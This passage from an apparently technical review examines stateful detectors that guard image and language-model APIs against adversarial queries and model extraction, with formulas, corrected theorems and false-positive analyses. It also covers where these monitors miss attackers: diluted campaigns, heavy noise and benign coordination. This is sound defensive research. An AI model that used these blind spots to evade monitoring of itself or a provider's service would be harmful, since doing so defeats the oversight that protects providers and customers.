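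Real matches are not independent. A holiday photograph may match nothing in a store of any size, while a scanned form on white paper may match thousands of other forms. The average rate would then rise more slowly than the formula predicts, but most of the errors would affect customers who send common kinds of image. Emptying the store daily limits the growth, but the same picture is then more likely to be refused late in the day than just after the store is emptied.

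To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1% with a million stored images, a provider would need the chance of a false match with each stored image to be about one in a billion. Requiring a stricter match would bring the chance closer to that, but would also miss more attacks.

### How strict is the trade-off?

Hooda and colleagues tried to prove how much detection a provider has to give up for fewer false positives. They begin with a simplified model in which d numbers describe each image. Every natural image lies near its own point on a grid of whole numbers. The detector rounds each of the d numbers to the nearest whole number, and flags an image if all its rounded numbers equal those of a stored image. A false positive occurs when a natural image rounds to a neighbouring grid point instead of its own. The attacker takes a natural image and adds random noise to every number, drawn from a normal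 distribution with standard deviation β. If f is the false-positive rate, the printed theorem is

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The last step of the printed proof contains an error. For an image that lies exactly on its grid point, the altered copy escapes detection if the noise moves at least one of the d numbers by more than 0.5. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that this happens to one particular number, and raising it to the power d gives the chance that it happens to all of them. The chance that it happens to at least one is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d, so the theorem should read

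detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] × (1 − f)

Suppose d is 10 and β is 0.25. The noise then has a 4.6% chance of moving a given number by more than 0.5. The chance that it moves all ten that far is about four in 100 trillion, so the printed ceiling is practically 100%, which is correct but too high to be useful. The chance that it moves at least one that far is 37%, so the corrected ceiling is about 63% when there are no false positives.

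Even the corrected theorem doesn't establish a trade-off. The detector catches only 63% of altered copies when the original image lies exactly on its grid point, where noise is least likely to change the rounding. No detector in this model can do better, however many false positives the provider accepts. A trade-off appears only if the provider can round more coarsely. If each rounded value covered two whole numbers instead of one, the detector would catch about 79% of altered copies in this example. But 1,024 (2^10) kinds of natural image would then share each set of rounded values, and the detector would flag any that arrived after another with the same values.

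A more general theorem by Hooda and colleagues drops the grid. It covers any detector that converts images into features and flags a new image whose features lie within a threshold distance of a stored image's. It assumes that the conversion multiplies the distance between two images by at least K_L and at most K_U. To keep the false-positive rate at f, the threshold must leave a share 1 − f of pairs of natural images outside it. Markov's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far above their average, then sets a maximum threshold that depends on M, the average distance between two natural images. The result is

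detection rate ≤ the chance that the noise has a length of at most (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − f)

The proof is sound, but the ceiling falls noticeably below 100% only if the attacker's noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated images. In the ImageNet measurements for Blacklight, successive attack images were on average at least 20 times closer together than unrelated images. For such attacks, the theorem allows perfect detection with no false positives. The theorem also defines f for a single pair of images, whereas a real detector compares each image with all those it has stored. Finally, the theorem requires features that change smoothly with the image, and Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that those of Blacklight and PIHA don't.

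Their experiments are more useful. They calculated the false-positive rates of Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds, using a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a collection of nearly 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images. For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 images and extrapolated because the full calculation took too much computing. They measured detection on only 100 images with noise added, so the detection rates are much less precise than the false-positive rates.

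As with any detector, thresholds that caught more altered copies also flagged more natural images. Heavier noise meant more false positives for the same detection rate, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once the noise's standard deviation passed 0.01. With heavier noise, however, the attacker also learns less from each answer about how to change the image, so a provider doesn't have to loosen its matching indefinitely.

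### Checking whether each query depended on the last

Lee and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off with a detector that first collects similar images and then tests whether the model's answers to them drift over time. An attacker's images should produce such a drift because the attacker chooses each one in response to the model's earlier answers. A camera sends its next frame whatever the model answered, so the answers to its images should vary at random.

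The similarity check resembles Blacklight's but is looser. It rounds pixel values to steps of 80 instead of 50 and adds secret random variation to the rounding. With the ImageNet settings, it needs only a little over 7 matches among 75 windows. It groups similar images into sequences and passes each sequence to the dependence check once the sequence contains 15 images.

The dependence check uses the model's scores, which are its estimated probabilities for each possible label. It takes the label that the model gave the first image and follows the score for that label through the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series are related to earlier ones:

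Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)]

Here n is the number of scores, r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring scores, r₂ the correlation between scores two queries apart, and so on up to h queries apart. A large Q means the scores are related over time. The detector flags the sequence if a Q that large would occur less than 2.5% of the time among unrelated scores. In a tuning test on sequences of 15 images, this setting caught every attack and flagged 2% of harmless sequences.

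For the main test, Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks into 7,000 harmless images, of which 5,000 came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and 2,000 were camera stills. They repeated the test with five kinds of attack and compared their detector with Blacklight, using both Blacklight's recommended settings and settings they had tuned for accuracy. The table shows the averages.

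| Images | Detector | Attack queries detected | Legitimate queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, recommended | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, recommended | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of flagged queries, but the reported figures don't add up to 100%, as they would under that definition. They make sense only if one is a share of attack queries and the other a share of legitimate queries.

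After tuning, Blacklight had no false positives but missed a third of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet. The dependence check avoided most of these misses. In their paper's summary, Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, against 0.42 for Blacklight, but the 0.06 is an average over the five attacks on ImageNet, and the rate reached 0.09 for one of them. They attribute these errors to photographs with similar backgrounds.

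Blacklight's 42% false positive rate on ImageNet depends heavily on the choice of test images. Camera stills made up 29% of the legitimate images, so a detector that flagged every still and nothing else would have a rate of 29%, close to Blacklight's 31% on CIFAR-10. The rate would be much lower for a service with no cameras among its customers and near 100% for a home-security company. The stills don't fully explain the ImageNet rate. Even if Blacklight flagged all 2,000 of them, it must also have flagged about 19% of the ordinary photographs, far more than the 0.1% in its published tests.

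A rate of 6% of queries is still high for a real service, especially since Lee and colleagues mention banning accounts and reporting them to the authorities as possible responses.

Real cameras might also fail the dependence check. In the main test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which removes any trend over time, but they kept the stills in order for the sequences of 50 images. Their detector flagged none of these ordered sequences and none of the noisy copies. At the 2% error rate from the tuning test, these 400 near-identical sequences should have produced about eight false alarms, so some may never have reached the dependence check.

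Real footage often changes gradually. As night falls or a lorry crosses the picture, each frame's score will be close to the one before. A camera also runs all day, so the detector has many chances to make a mistake. If it tested each block of 15 frames separately and each test had a 2% chance of a false alarm, a feed would have an even chance of being flagged after about 500 frames, which is less than nine minutes at one frame a second.

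### Would a user who keeps retrying pass?

The Ljung–Box test shows that scores are related over time, but not why. It needs 15 similar images, so the detector won't flag a user who retries only a few times. With more attempts, the result depends on how the user chooses the next image.

A program that resends exactly the same image should get the same score every time. The correlations in the formula then become zero divided by zero, so the result depends on how the provider's software handles undefined values.

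A developer might send 15 increasingly blurred copies of a photograph to find out when the model stops recognising it. The developer prepares all the copies in advance, so no answer influences the next query. But if the score falls by the same amount each time, the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8. Using that correlation alone, the test statistic Q is 11.7. Unrelated scores would exceed that value less than once in a thousand times, so the detector would flag the developer.

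The hardest case is a user who changes each input in response to the model's answers. A document-scanning app, for example, might sharpen a picture of a receipt, check the model's score, and keep adjusting until the score is high enough. An attacker follows the same procedure for a different purpose. Large changes, such as a tighter crop, may alter the picture enough to escape the similarity check, but a long run of small adjustments would probably fail both checks. Lee and colleagues tested camera stills and noisy copies but not inputs from users of this kind, so the false-positive rate for these users is unknown.

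## Why do detectors of model copying flag heavy and specialised customers?

Extraction detectors measure how far apart a customer's queries lie, how much of the input space they cover, or how closely they resemble past traffic or the model's training data. They can't rely on close matches between queries, because copying a model doesn't require near-identical inputs. Each design relies on an assumption about normal queries. A customer with one narrow task, prompts built from a template or data from an unusual source can violate that assumption without copying anything. Heavy users face an extra risk of being wrongly flagged, because a detector that checks queries in fixed-size batches tests them more often.

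### PRADA and the bell curve

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, described their detector as the first general one for model extraction. It follows one client at a time:

1. The model classifies the client's new image, say as a stop sign. PRADA measures the distance, pixel by pixel, from this image to each of the client's stored images of the same class, and adds the smallest distance to a list.
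2. It also stores the new image, unless the image lies unusually close to one already stored.
3. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme values and computes how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve.
4. It flags the client if the fit falls below a threshold.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)² / [(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]

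Here x₁ to xₙ are the distances in ascending order and x̄ is their average. The weights a₁ to aₙ depend on the expected ordered values of a normal sample. W is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower otherwise.

Distances between random points in a bounded space follow a nearly normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary client's images to behave much like random points. The attackers they considered start with a few real images and alter each by a fixed step, so the same distances recur. But their detector, PRADA, records the distance to the nearest stored image, and the smallest of many random values doesn't generally follow a normal distribution. So whether a legitimate client passes PRADA's test for normality depends on the client's data.

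To measure false positives, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 legitimate clients, each sending 6,000 images to a model that reads handwritten digits or one that recognises German road signs. Ten of the 30 sent pictures made of random pixels, which few paying customers would do. The test divided each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted a false positive if PRADA raised any alarm during a chunk. On digits, PRADA caught every attack with no false positives. On road signs, the result depended on the threshold:

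| Threshold for W | Legitimate chunks flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.0% | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.6% | 1 of 4 |
| 0.94 | 0.1%, without the car | None |

Another simulated client was a self-driving car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches. The car triggered many false positives at a threshold of 0.94, and the 0.1% figure excludes it. None of these thresholds caught all four attacks without also flagging the car. Juuti and colleagues conceded that PRADA may not be reliably deployable in all scenarios, although they report no false positives in their summary.

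Counting alarms per chunk also understates a client's chance of being flagged. If each chunk had an independent 0.6% chance of raising an alarm, about half of all clients would trigger at least one in 6,000 queries. The actual alarms probably fell on fewer clients, because PRADA computes W from a client's whole history, and a client with unusual data would keep triggering alarms.

### Too similar or too varied

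SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account. It identifies them using a neural network trained to recognise altered versions of an image. According to Zhao and colleagues, SEAT relies on the observation that the similarities among extraction queries often differ from those among ordinary queries.

When Liu and colleagues tested PRADA and SEAT on text, both detectors flagged legitimate traffic about as often as attacks, so a flag was no evidence of an attack. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attacking query streams and 51.6% of legitimate ones, and SEAT flagged 15.0% of attacking accounts and 14.3% of legitimate ones.

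Other designers treat broad use as the warning sign. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, models that turn an input into a list of numbers for other software to use. It assumes that a legitimate user has one task and so covers a small part of the encoder's range, while a copier has to cover much more. The defence penalises accounts in proportion to their coverage, which would spare a specialist but hurt a company that indexes pictures for hundreds of clients. CAP, a 2026 defence for language models by Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, also scores coverage.

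Attacks can deviate in either direction. When Liu and colleagues flagged text windows only in the direction each method expected, SEAT's score caught 34% of windows containing attacks, averaged over different shares of attack queries. When they flagged deviations in both directions, it caught 78%, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 13% of windows. CAP's false-positive rate rose from 6.6% to 12.6%. A provider that adopts the two-sided rule catches more copiers but risks wrongly flagging both its most specialised and its most varied customers.

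### Customers whose data differ from the training data

Another group of detectors compares a customer's queries with the model's training data. The customer's images may come from a different camera or show things that are not in that data.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues tested the second case in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). Their detector, VarDetect, compares each user's last 100 images with the training images and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. They trained models on half the classes in three collections (clothing, road signs and house numbers) and simulated a legitimate user who sent only images from the other half. At a threshold of 0.25, this user triggered an alarm on clothing and road signs. At 0.5, no legitimate user triggered one, and the detector still caught all three types of attacker. At 1.0, it began to miss attackers who sent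 unrelated photographs.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore looks better, but Pal and colleagues used 0.25 in their main test of the defence, where the only legitimate users they considered had familiar classes. The test shows how well VarDetect hinders copying at a setting that would have blocked some honest customers. It also gives only a yes or no for each kind of user, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from it.

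Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, made a more detailed test with a detector called D-ADD. It assumes that legitimate queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. D-ADD keeps a window of each account's latest images, in the form of the features that the model itself computes, and groups them by the class the model assigns. For each class c it then computes a distance from the training images of that class:

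d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½]

The first term compares the average features of the training images (μ_r) with those of the account's images (μ_a). The second compares how the features vary around those averages, which the matrices Σ_r and Σ_a describe. Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by each class's share of the window. If the score exceeds the threshold, the API returns a random label, so a wrongly flagged customer gets wrong answers and no error message.

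Comparing queries class by class protects customers with narrow tasks. If a customer sends only threes, fives and eights, the detector compares them only with training images of those digits. A simpler version that pooled all the classes did poorly when legitimate users sent images from only a few classes.

Mei and colleagues drew their legitimate queries from image collections other than the training data, and sometimes limited them to a few classes. They sent the digit model scanned digits from a postal collection, and the CIFAR-10 model photographs from the STL-10 collection. For each group, they set the threshold so that D-ADD flagged 5% of the legitimate queries, and measured how many attack queries it missed. An extended version of the paper, *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds a correction that moves each query's features towards the classes it resembles. Both versions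 used windows of 16 images in these tests.

| Legitimate images | Attack queries missed, original | Attack queries missed, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Postal digits, all 10 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Postal digits, 7 of 10 | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Postal digits, 3 of 10 | 14.5% | 5.8% |
| STL-10, 9 classes | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| STL-10, 7 classes | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| STL-10, 3 classes | 1.8% | 3.0% |

When legitimate users sent images from the same collection as the training data, the original version of the detector missed no attacks on either model. Detection was harder when their images came from a different source, and on digits a narrower range of classes made it harder still. The correction improved results on digits but worsened them on photographs.

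These figures don't show how often D-ADD would flag such customers in practice. The test used a different threshold for each group, chosen to keep the false-positive rate at 5% of queries, whereas a provider has one threshold for everybody. Mei and colleagues set theirs so that the model lost almost no accuracy on images like its training data. Customers with other images would exceed it more often, but neither paper reports how much more often. The evidence that the defence barely affects service, a loss of at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy in the original paper, comes only from images like the training data.

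Window size also affects the errors. Averages computed from a few images vary a lot by chance, so the scores of legitimate and attacking accounts overlap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, D-ADD without the correction missed over 30% of attack queries with windows of 32 images and 11% with windows of 256, again at a 5% false-positive rate. With the correction, it missed 4.8% with windows of 32. But a large window can hurt honest customers, because a batch of odd images stays in it until enough new queries push it out, and meanwhile the batch can spoil the answers to normal queries.

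### Comparing a window of text with past traffic

A general language model has learned from text of almost every kind, so distance from its training data says little about a customer. The detector that Liu and colleagues proposed in June 2026 compares windows of 1,500 queries with past legitimate traffic instead. Its measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way to judge whether two samples come from the same source, which Pal and colleagues had already used for images:

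MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first average is the similarity between two queries in a batch of past traffic, the second is the similarity between two queries in the new window, and the third is the similarity between a past query and a new one. The similarity of two queries, whose lists of numbers are a and b, is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how fast it falls, and the detector averages the results for four values of σ. If the window and the past traffic have the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is near zero.

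Liu and colleagues tested this detector on fourteen pairings of legitimate and attacking text. They adapted six other methods, including the three below, to the same windows, so PRADA's rate here differs from the rate for its original design.

| Detector | Legitimate windows flagged, average | Range across pairings | Attack-only windows detected | Windows with 10% attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
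| MMD | 0.3% | 0.0–1.3% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 1.3–40.7% | 77.8% | 25.4% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 0.0–44.0% | 100.0% | 64.5% |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 6.0–40.0% | 95.4% | 34.8% |

The averages combine very different false positive rates for different kinds of legitimate text. PRADA and SEAT each flagged over 40% of windows of news items, and CAP flagged 40% of windows of medical questions. SEAT flagged no windows of yes-or-no questions.

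MMD was clearly the best of the four, but part of its lead probably comes from averaging 20 comparisons for each test window while using a threshold based on single comparisons. If the batches are independent, the variance of the averaged score is proportional to 2 + 6/L, where L is the number of comparisons, so going from one comparison to 20 cuts the standard deviation by almost half. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold that 5% of single comparisons exceed would flag about 0.5% of windows with five comparisons and 0.1% with 20. The measured rates were 5.3% with one comparison and 0.3% with both five and 20, which supports this explanation. A provider that recalibrated the threshold on averaged scores, with the same 5% target, should flag about 5% of windows.

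Other settings had less effect on the false-positive rate. Across five models for turning text into numbers, it ranged from 0.3% to 1.7% of windows. Shrinking the windows to 100 queries kept the rate low but made the detector miss most diluted attacks. On five of the pairings, when a tenth of the queries in a window were attacks, the detector caught 4.8% of 100-query windows, compared with 93.6% of 1,500-query windows.

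### How much evidence lies behind 0.3%

The per-pairing results imply that MMD flagged six of 2,100 legitimate windows. However, four sets of legitimate queries are each used in two of the fourteen pairings, with a different attack each time, and both pairings appear to share the same legitimate windows. Without the repeats, MMD flagged four of 1,500 windows.

Even those windows are not independent. Each run drew 50 windows of 1,500 queries, 75,000 in all, from the fifth of a collection that Liu and colleagues had held back. Unless the whole collection has at least 375,000 queries, some must appear in more than one window. BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, has only about 16,000. A fifth of that is about 3,200, so any two windows would share around half their queries.

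This overlap can cause many false positives. Another method, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of past traffic, had an average false-positive rate of 33.3% on medical questions, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three runs. Those numbers are possible only if it flagged no legitimate windows in two runs and all 50 in the third. The runs differed only in their random draws from the same questions. MMD had no false positives in any of the three runs, but each run is more like one large test than 50 separate ones.

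### Customers missing from the test

Liu and colleagues drew the test windows at random from the same collections as the reference traffic. Every simulated customer therefore sends a typical mix of queries, no new customers arrive, and the traffic doesn't change over time. They acknowledge that legitimate traffic may drift and make a threshold outdated, and the false positive rate rose sharply when Khilar ran the detector on real chat logs.

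Under this formula, a specialist can score higher than a copier. Suppose a service's past traffic covers ten equally common topics, and two queries have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. The average similarity within past traffic is then 0.1. A firm that asks only about tax law has an average similarity of 1 within its own window and 0.1 with past traffic, so its MMD² is 0.1 + 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. A copier who spreads queries evenly over all ten topics scores 0. If the provider judged each account separately, it would flag the firm and miss the copier. The provider can avoid this by mixing many customers' queries in each window, but then a flag doesn't identify which customer caused it.

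Khilar's own detector, which looks for groups of accounts with similar queries, has the same weakness. When a few accounts ran a standard set of school mathematics problems through the model, as a company might to evaluate it before buying, the detector raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for real distillation. A test covering many subjects raised an alarm in only 2 to 7% of weeks. Khilar concluded that the detector finds coordinated groups asking about topics that are rare in ordinary traffic, whatever their reason.

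Templates can have the same effect as a narrow topic. In one of Liu and colleagues' pairings, the legitimate queries were quiz questions from the SQuAD collection, and the attack queries were SQuAD questions wrapped in a fixed template. MMD caught every window with attacks, even when attacks made up only 5% of the queries. Both sets contained the same kind of question, so the detector must have reacted largely to the template. It would probably also flag a legitimate customer whose software adds standard instructions to every question. In Khilar's tests, a fixed template raised the detection rate for generated mathematics questions from 79% to 94%.

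The source of the text also matters. Some of the attacks used sentences from Wikipedia. When these sentences made up 5% of a window, MMD caught 4% of the windows if the legitimate queries were questions from SQuAD or BoolQ, which both pair their questions with Wikipedia passages. When the legitimate queries were film reviews, MMD caught a different attack that also drew on Wikipedia every time. A customer who sends encyclopedia text to a service that mostly handles reviews would stand out just as clearly.

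Heavy customers risk false flags even if their queries are typical. An account that sends 15,000 queries a day fills ten windows a day, or about 300 a month. If each window had an independent 0.3% chance of a false flag, the account would have a 59% chance of at least one within a month. An account that sends 1,500 queries a month fills one window, so it would have a 0.3% chance.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a trap for suspected copiers of language models. Its suspicion score rises for long queries and for words such as "define" and "explain". A simulated medical student who asked mostly for definitions and explanations scored somewhat higher than ordinary users (0.52 against 0.48 at the 95th percentile) but never set off the trap. However, each simulated session had only 50 queries, which a business customer can send in a minute, and the paper acknowledges that error rates per query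 may understate the risk for heavy users.

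## What happens to these detectors on real traffic?

On real traffic, most extraction detectors raise far more false alarms than their thresholds are meant to allow. Khilar, an independent researcher, ran several of them on a public log of ChatGPT conversations and set each to raise an alarm in 1% of weeks without an attack. The best-calibrated detector flagged 0.7% of clean traffic windows. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which compares a window of queries with past traffic, flagged 11.6%. A clean week can look like an attack because ordinary users often behave alike and their queries change from month to month.

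### A million chat messages and one frozen test

The log, WildChat, identifies users only by a scrambled version of their network address, so Khilar treated each address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million English messages that 98,331 addresses sent over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024, and tested them on the last 24 of those weeks. Khilar kept adjusting the detectors after seeing the test results, so those results are probably too favorable. Khilar therefore froze every setting and ran one final test on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, which Khilar had not used in the design.

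Khilar tested 40 clean windows for each development week. The false-positive rates below are the share of clean windows that were flagged. A window held 64 to 364 accounts. To simulate an attack, Khilar replaced 50 accounts in a window with accounts that sent questions from a maths dataset. These accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or about 33 each, so none of them stood out by volume.

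Khilar's own monitor judges groups of accounts:

1. It combines the numbers that represent each query's topic into one profile per account.
2. It compares each profile with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't stand out just for asking about something popular.
3. It finds the group of accounts whose profiles deviate from normal in the most similar way.
4. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

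The score is

score = ln(S_broad) − ln(S_fine)

S_broad measures how tightly the group's queries cluster by general topic, and S_fine measures how tightly they cluster when only near-duplicates count as close. Both are 1 for unrelated queries. A busier week or a shift in what everybody asks tends to change both together, which cancels out much of the effect.

| Detector (target 1%) | Clean windows flagged | Maths campaigns detected |
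|---|---|---|
| Khilar's group score | 0.7% | 93% |
| Fraudar, which looks for dense groups of accounts | 2.9% | 1% or less |
| Change in all traffic taken together | 4.1% | 71% |
| Each account judged alone | 5.3% | 1% or less |
| MMD | 11.6% | 60% |

In the development weeks, only the group score met its false-positive target. Judging each account separately produced five times as many false alarms as intended and caught almost no attacks. A test based on the busiest accounts' share of traffic had the highest false-positive rate, 14.2%.

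The frozen test also included two later versions of the group score. One uses only the direction of each account's deviation from normal, not its size, so that a single user who asks only about chemistry homework can't dominate the result. The other scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. Khilar repeated the test with a second text encoder (the software that turns queries into numbers) and with larger windows.

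| Clean windows flagged (target 1%) | Original score | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder, 64 to 252 accounts | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Second encoder | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| First encoder, 260 to 469 accounts | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the target rate. This figure is rough because the false alarms counted in the first row all fell in two or three of the 17 weeks. One more week like those could have raised the rate considerably.

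### Why 0.3% in the laboratory became 11.6%

When Liu and colleagues tested their own MMD detector, it flagged 0.3% of legitimate windows. Neither the use of real chat messages nor the encoder explains the difference from Khilar's result. One of Liu and colleagues' sets of legitimate queries was medical questions from WildChat itself, and the detector flagged none of those windows. They also measured 0.3% with MiniLM, the encoder Khilar used.

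Liu and colleagues split each collection at random into past and new queries, so the traffic could not change between calibration and testing. Khilar instead calibrated on eight weeks of traffic and tested on the following week. From one week to the next, topics shift, the number of active users changes, and people with unusual habits arrive.

The detector with the stricter target had the higher false positive rate. Khilar set the threshold for a rate of 1% and got 11.6%, while Liu and colleagues aimed for 5% and got 0.3%, probably because their detector averages many comparisons.

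The windows were also built differently. The laboratory test drew 1,500 queries at random for each window, which scattered any one person's messages. Khilar's windows kept each account's week of queries together, so a heavy user with an odd interest could shift the whole result. Khilar didn't change these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The MMD test ranked windows well. Given a random attacked window and a random clean one, it scored the attacked one higher 94% of the time, compared with 88% for Khilar's group score. Much of its trouble came from thresholds that suited past weeks but not the next one. But even with thresholds chosen afterwards to give exactly 1% false positives, it caught only 58% of the maths campaigns, while the group score caught 80%.

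### Benign coordination

Khilar uses the term "benign coordination" for unrelated legitimate users sending similar queries at the same time. Students with the same homework deadline ask about the same exercises, and a company's software may send queries built from one template through several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group in a week will always find one, even if no one is attacking.

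The highest-scoring legitimate traffic sets a barrier that an attack has to exceed before the monitor can detect it. For a 1% false-positive rate, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring legitimate group exceeds in only 1% of clean weeks. A provider can measure it from many clean weeks of traffic without having seen an attack.

Khilar showed the effect in a simulation with invented users. The detectors caught every attack when there was no coordination among 100 accounts. Khilar then added groups of ten legitimate accounts that sent half their queries about one narrow subject. Once a typical window contained one such group, the detectors caught none of the attacks. The legitimate groups' queries were 83 to 159 times as concentrated as unrelated queries, compared with 26 to 30 times for the attackers' queries. A threshold low enough to catch the attackers would also have flagged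 the legitimate groups.

In theory, the threshold a campaign must exceed to be detected should rise with the number of legitimate groups. If an average week contains ten such groups and their scores are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of weeks requires a threshold that only about one in 1,000 of them exceeds. In Khilar's data, however, the threshold stayed roughly flat as the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts. Khilar built those populations by pooling accounts from different weeks, which removes most of the coordination that arises when people react to the same deadline or news.

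Benign coordination also changes over time. To measure it, Khilar compared the strongest pattern shared by accounts in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling queries among the accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the 17 later weeks, or 3.06 with the second encoder. A provider that measured coordination only once, in a quiet period, would therefore underestimate how often legitimate groups look like attacks.

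Other kinds of detector that group similar queries can also block legitimate users. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that its stateful defence blocked 3.5% of benign traffic from public chat data, while a stateless classifier blocked 0.35%.

### The most that any detector can catch

If some legitimate groups behave exactly like the attackers, no improvement to the detector can separate them. Khilar states this as a limit. Let α be the false-positive rate that the provider accepts, as a share of clean weeks, and let π be the share of clean weeks in which such a legitimate group appears. Then

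detection rate ≤ α / π

Suppose the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of clean weeks (α), and the legitimate group appears in 20% of clean weeks (π). Out of 1,000 clean weeks, ten can have false alarms and 200 contain the group. Even if all ten false alarms occur in weeks with the group, the detector flags only 5% of those weeks. A week with the attackers looks just like a week with the group, so the detector can catch the attackers at most 5% of the time.

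The formula also implies that the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 18% of clean weeks to detect 90% of attacks in this example. At a 1% false-positive rate, the formula would not limit detection if the legitimate group appeared in 1% of weeks or fewer, since α/π would be at least 1.

The limit applies to anyone who sees only the queries, including a human reviewer. It assumes that the legitimate group has as many accounts as the attackers, sends queries with the same statistical pattern, and acts independently of everyone else that week. Real groups seldom match attackers that closely, so a provider can't calculate its maximum detection rate from the formula alone. A provider can get around the limit by using information that differs between attackers and customers, such as payment records.

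### Customers who test a model look like distillers

Evaluation is the clearest case of legitimate work that resembles an attack. In the development weeks, some harmless groups ran GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. They set off Khilar's original detector about 80% of the time, as often as distillation did.

The frozen test gave similar results, except that the direction-only version was easier on the smallest group.

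| Share of windows flagged, frozen test | Original score | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Khilar measured the false-positive rates of 1 to 2% on the chat log alone, so they don't include these runs. Suppose a provider calibrated the original detector on such traffic, and a benchmark run then took place in one week out of five. If each of those weeks had an 80% chance of an alarm, about 17% of all weeks would have a false alarm. The provider could raise the threshold until benchmark runs no longer triggered alarms, but the detector would then miss most distillation of the same kind.

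Khilar designed the score to pick out machine-generated questions, which cover a topic without repeating themselves, but it didn't work that way in tests. In one comparison, the detector caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and 79% of those that used generated ones. Detection depends on how rare the subject is in ordinary traffic.

Khilar also ran the groups that the monitor had picked out through a classifier that distinguishes dataset questions from chat messages. The classifier caught no campaigns at a 1% false-positive rate. In every week, the accounts whose queries looked most like a dataset were legitimate.

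### Calibrating on whole weeks

Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks of traffic. These thresholds gave false alarms in 12% of later clean weeks because those weeks had more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and overall traffic had moved away from the fixed reference.

A common statistical shortcut for getting more calibration data makes matters worse. A provider might build artificial clean weeks by drawing accounts at random from many real weeks. These artificial weeks lack the coordination that homework deadlines and company scripts create across accounts, so the threshold comes out too low. In the simulation with the strongest benign coordination, this shortcut produced false alarms in 31% of clean windows for one detector and 100% for another. Sampling whole past windows, which preserves the coordination, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

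Khilar's remedy is to calibrate on recent whole weeks, comparing each with the traffic just before it, as the monitor does with a new week. This helped an early version of the monitor that had a target of 5%.

| Threshold set from | Clean windows flagged, 100 accounts | Clean windows flagged, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Early weeks, once | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Recent whole weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Recent whole weeks, each compared with earlier traffic | 3.4% | 28.7% |

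The method met the target with 100 accounts, but with 500 it gave more than five times as many false alarms as intended. Most of the detectors in the 1% comparison also missed their target, even though Khilar calibrated them on whole weeks. The group score did better because it depends less on population size and general shifts in topic.

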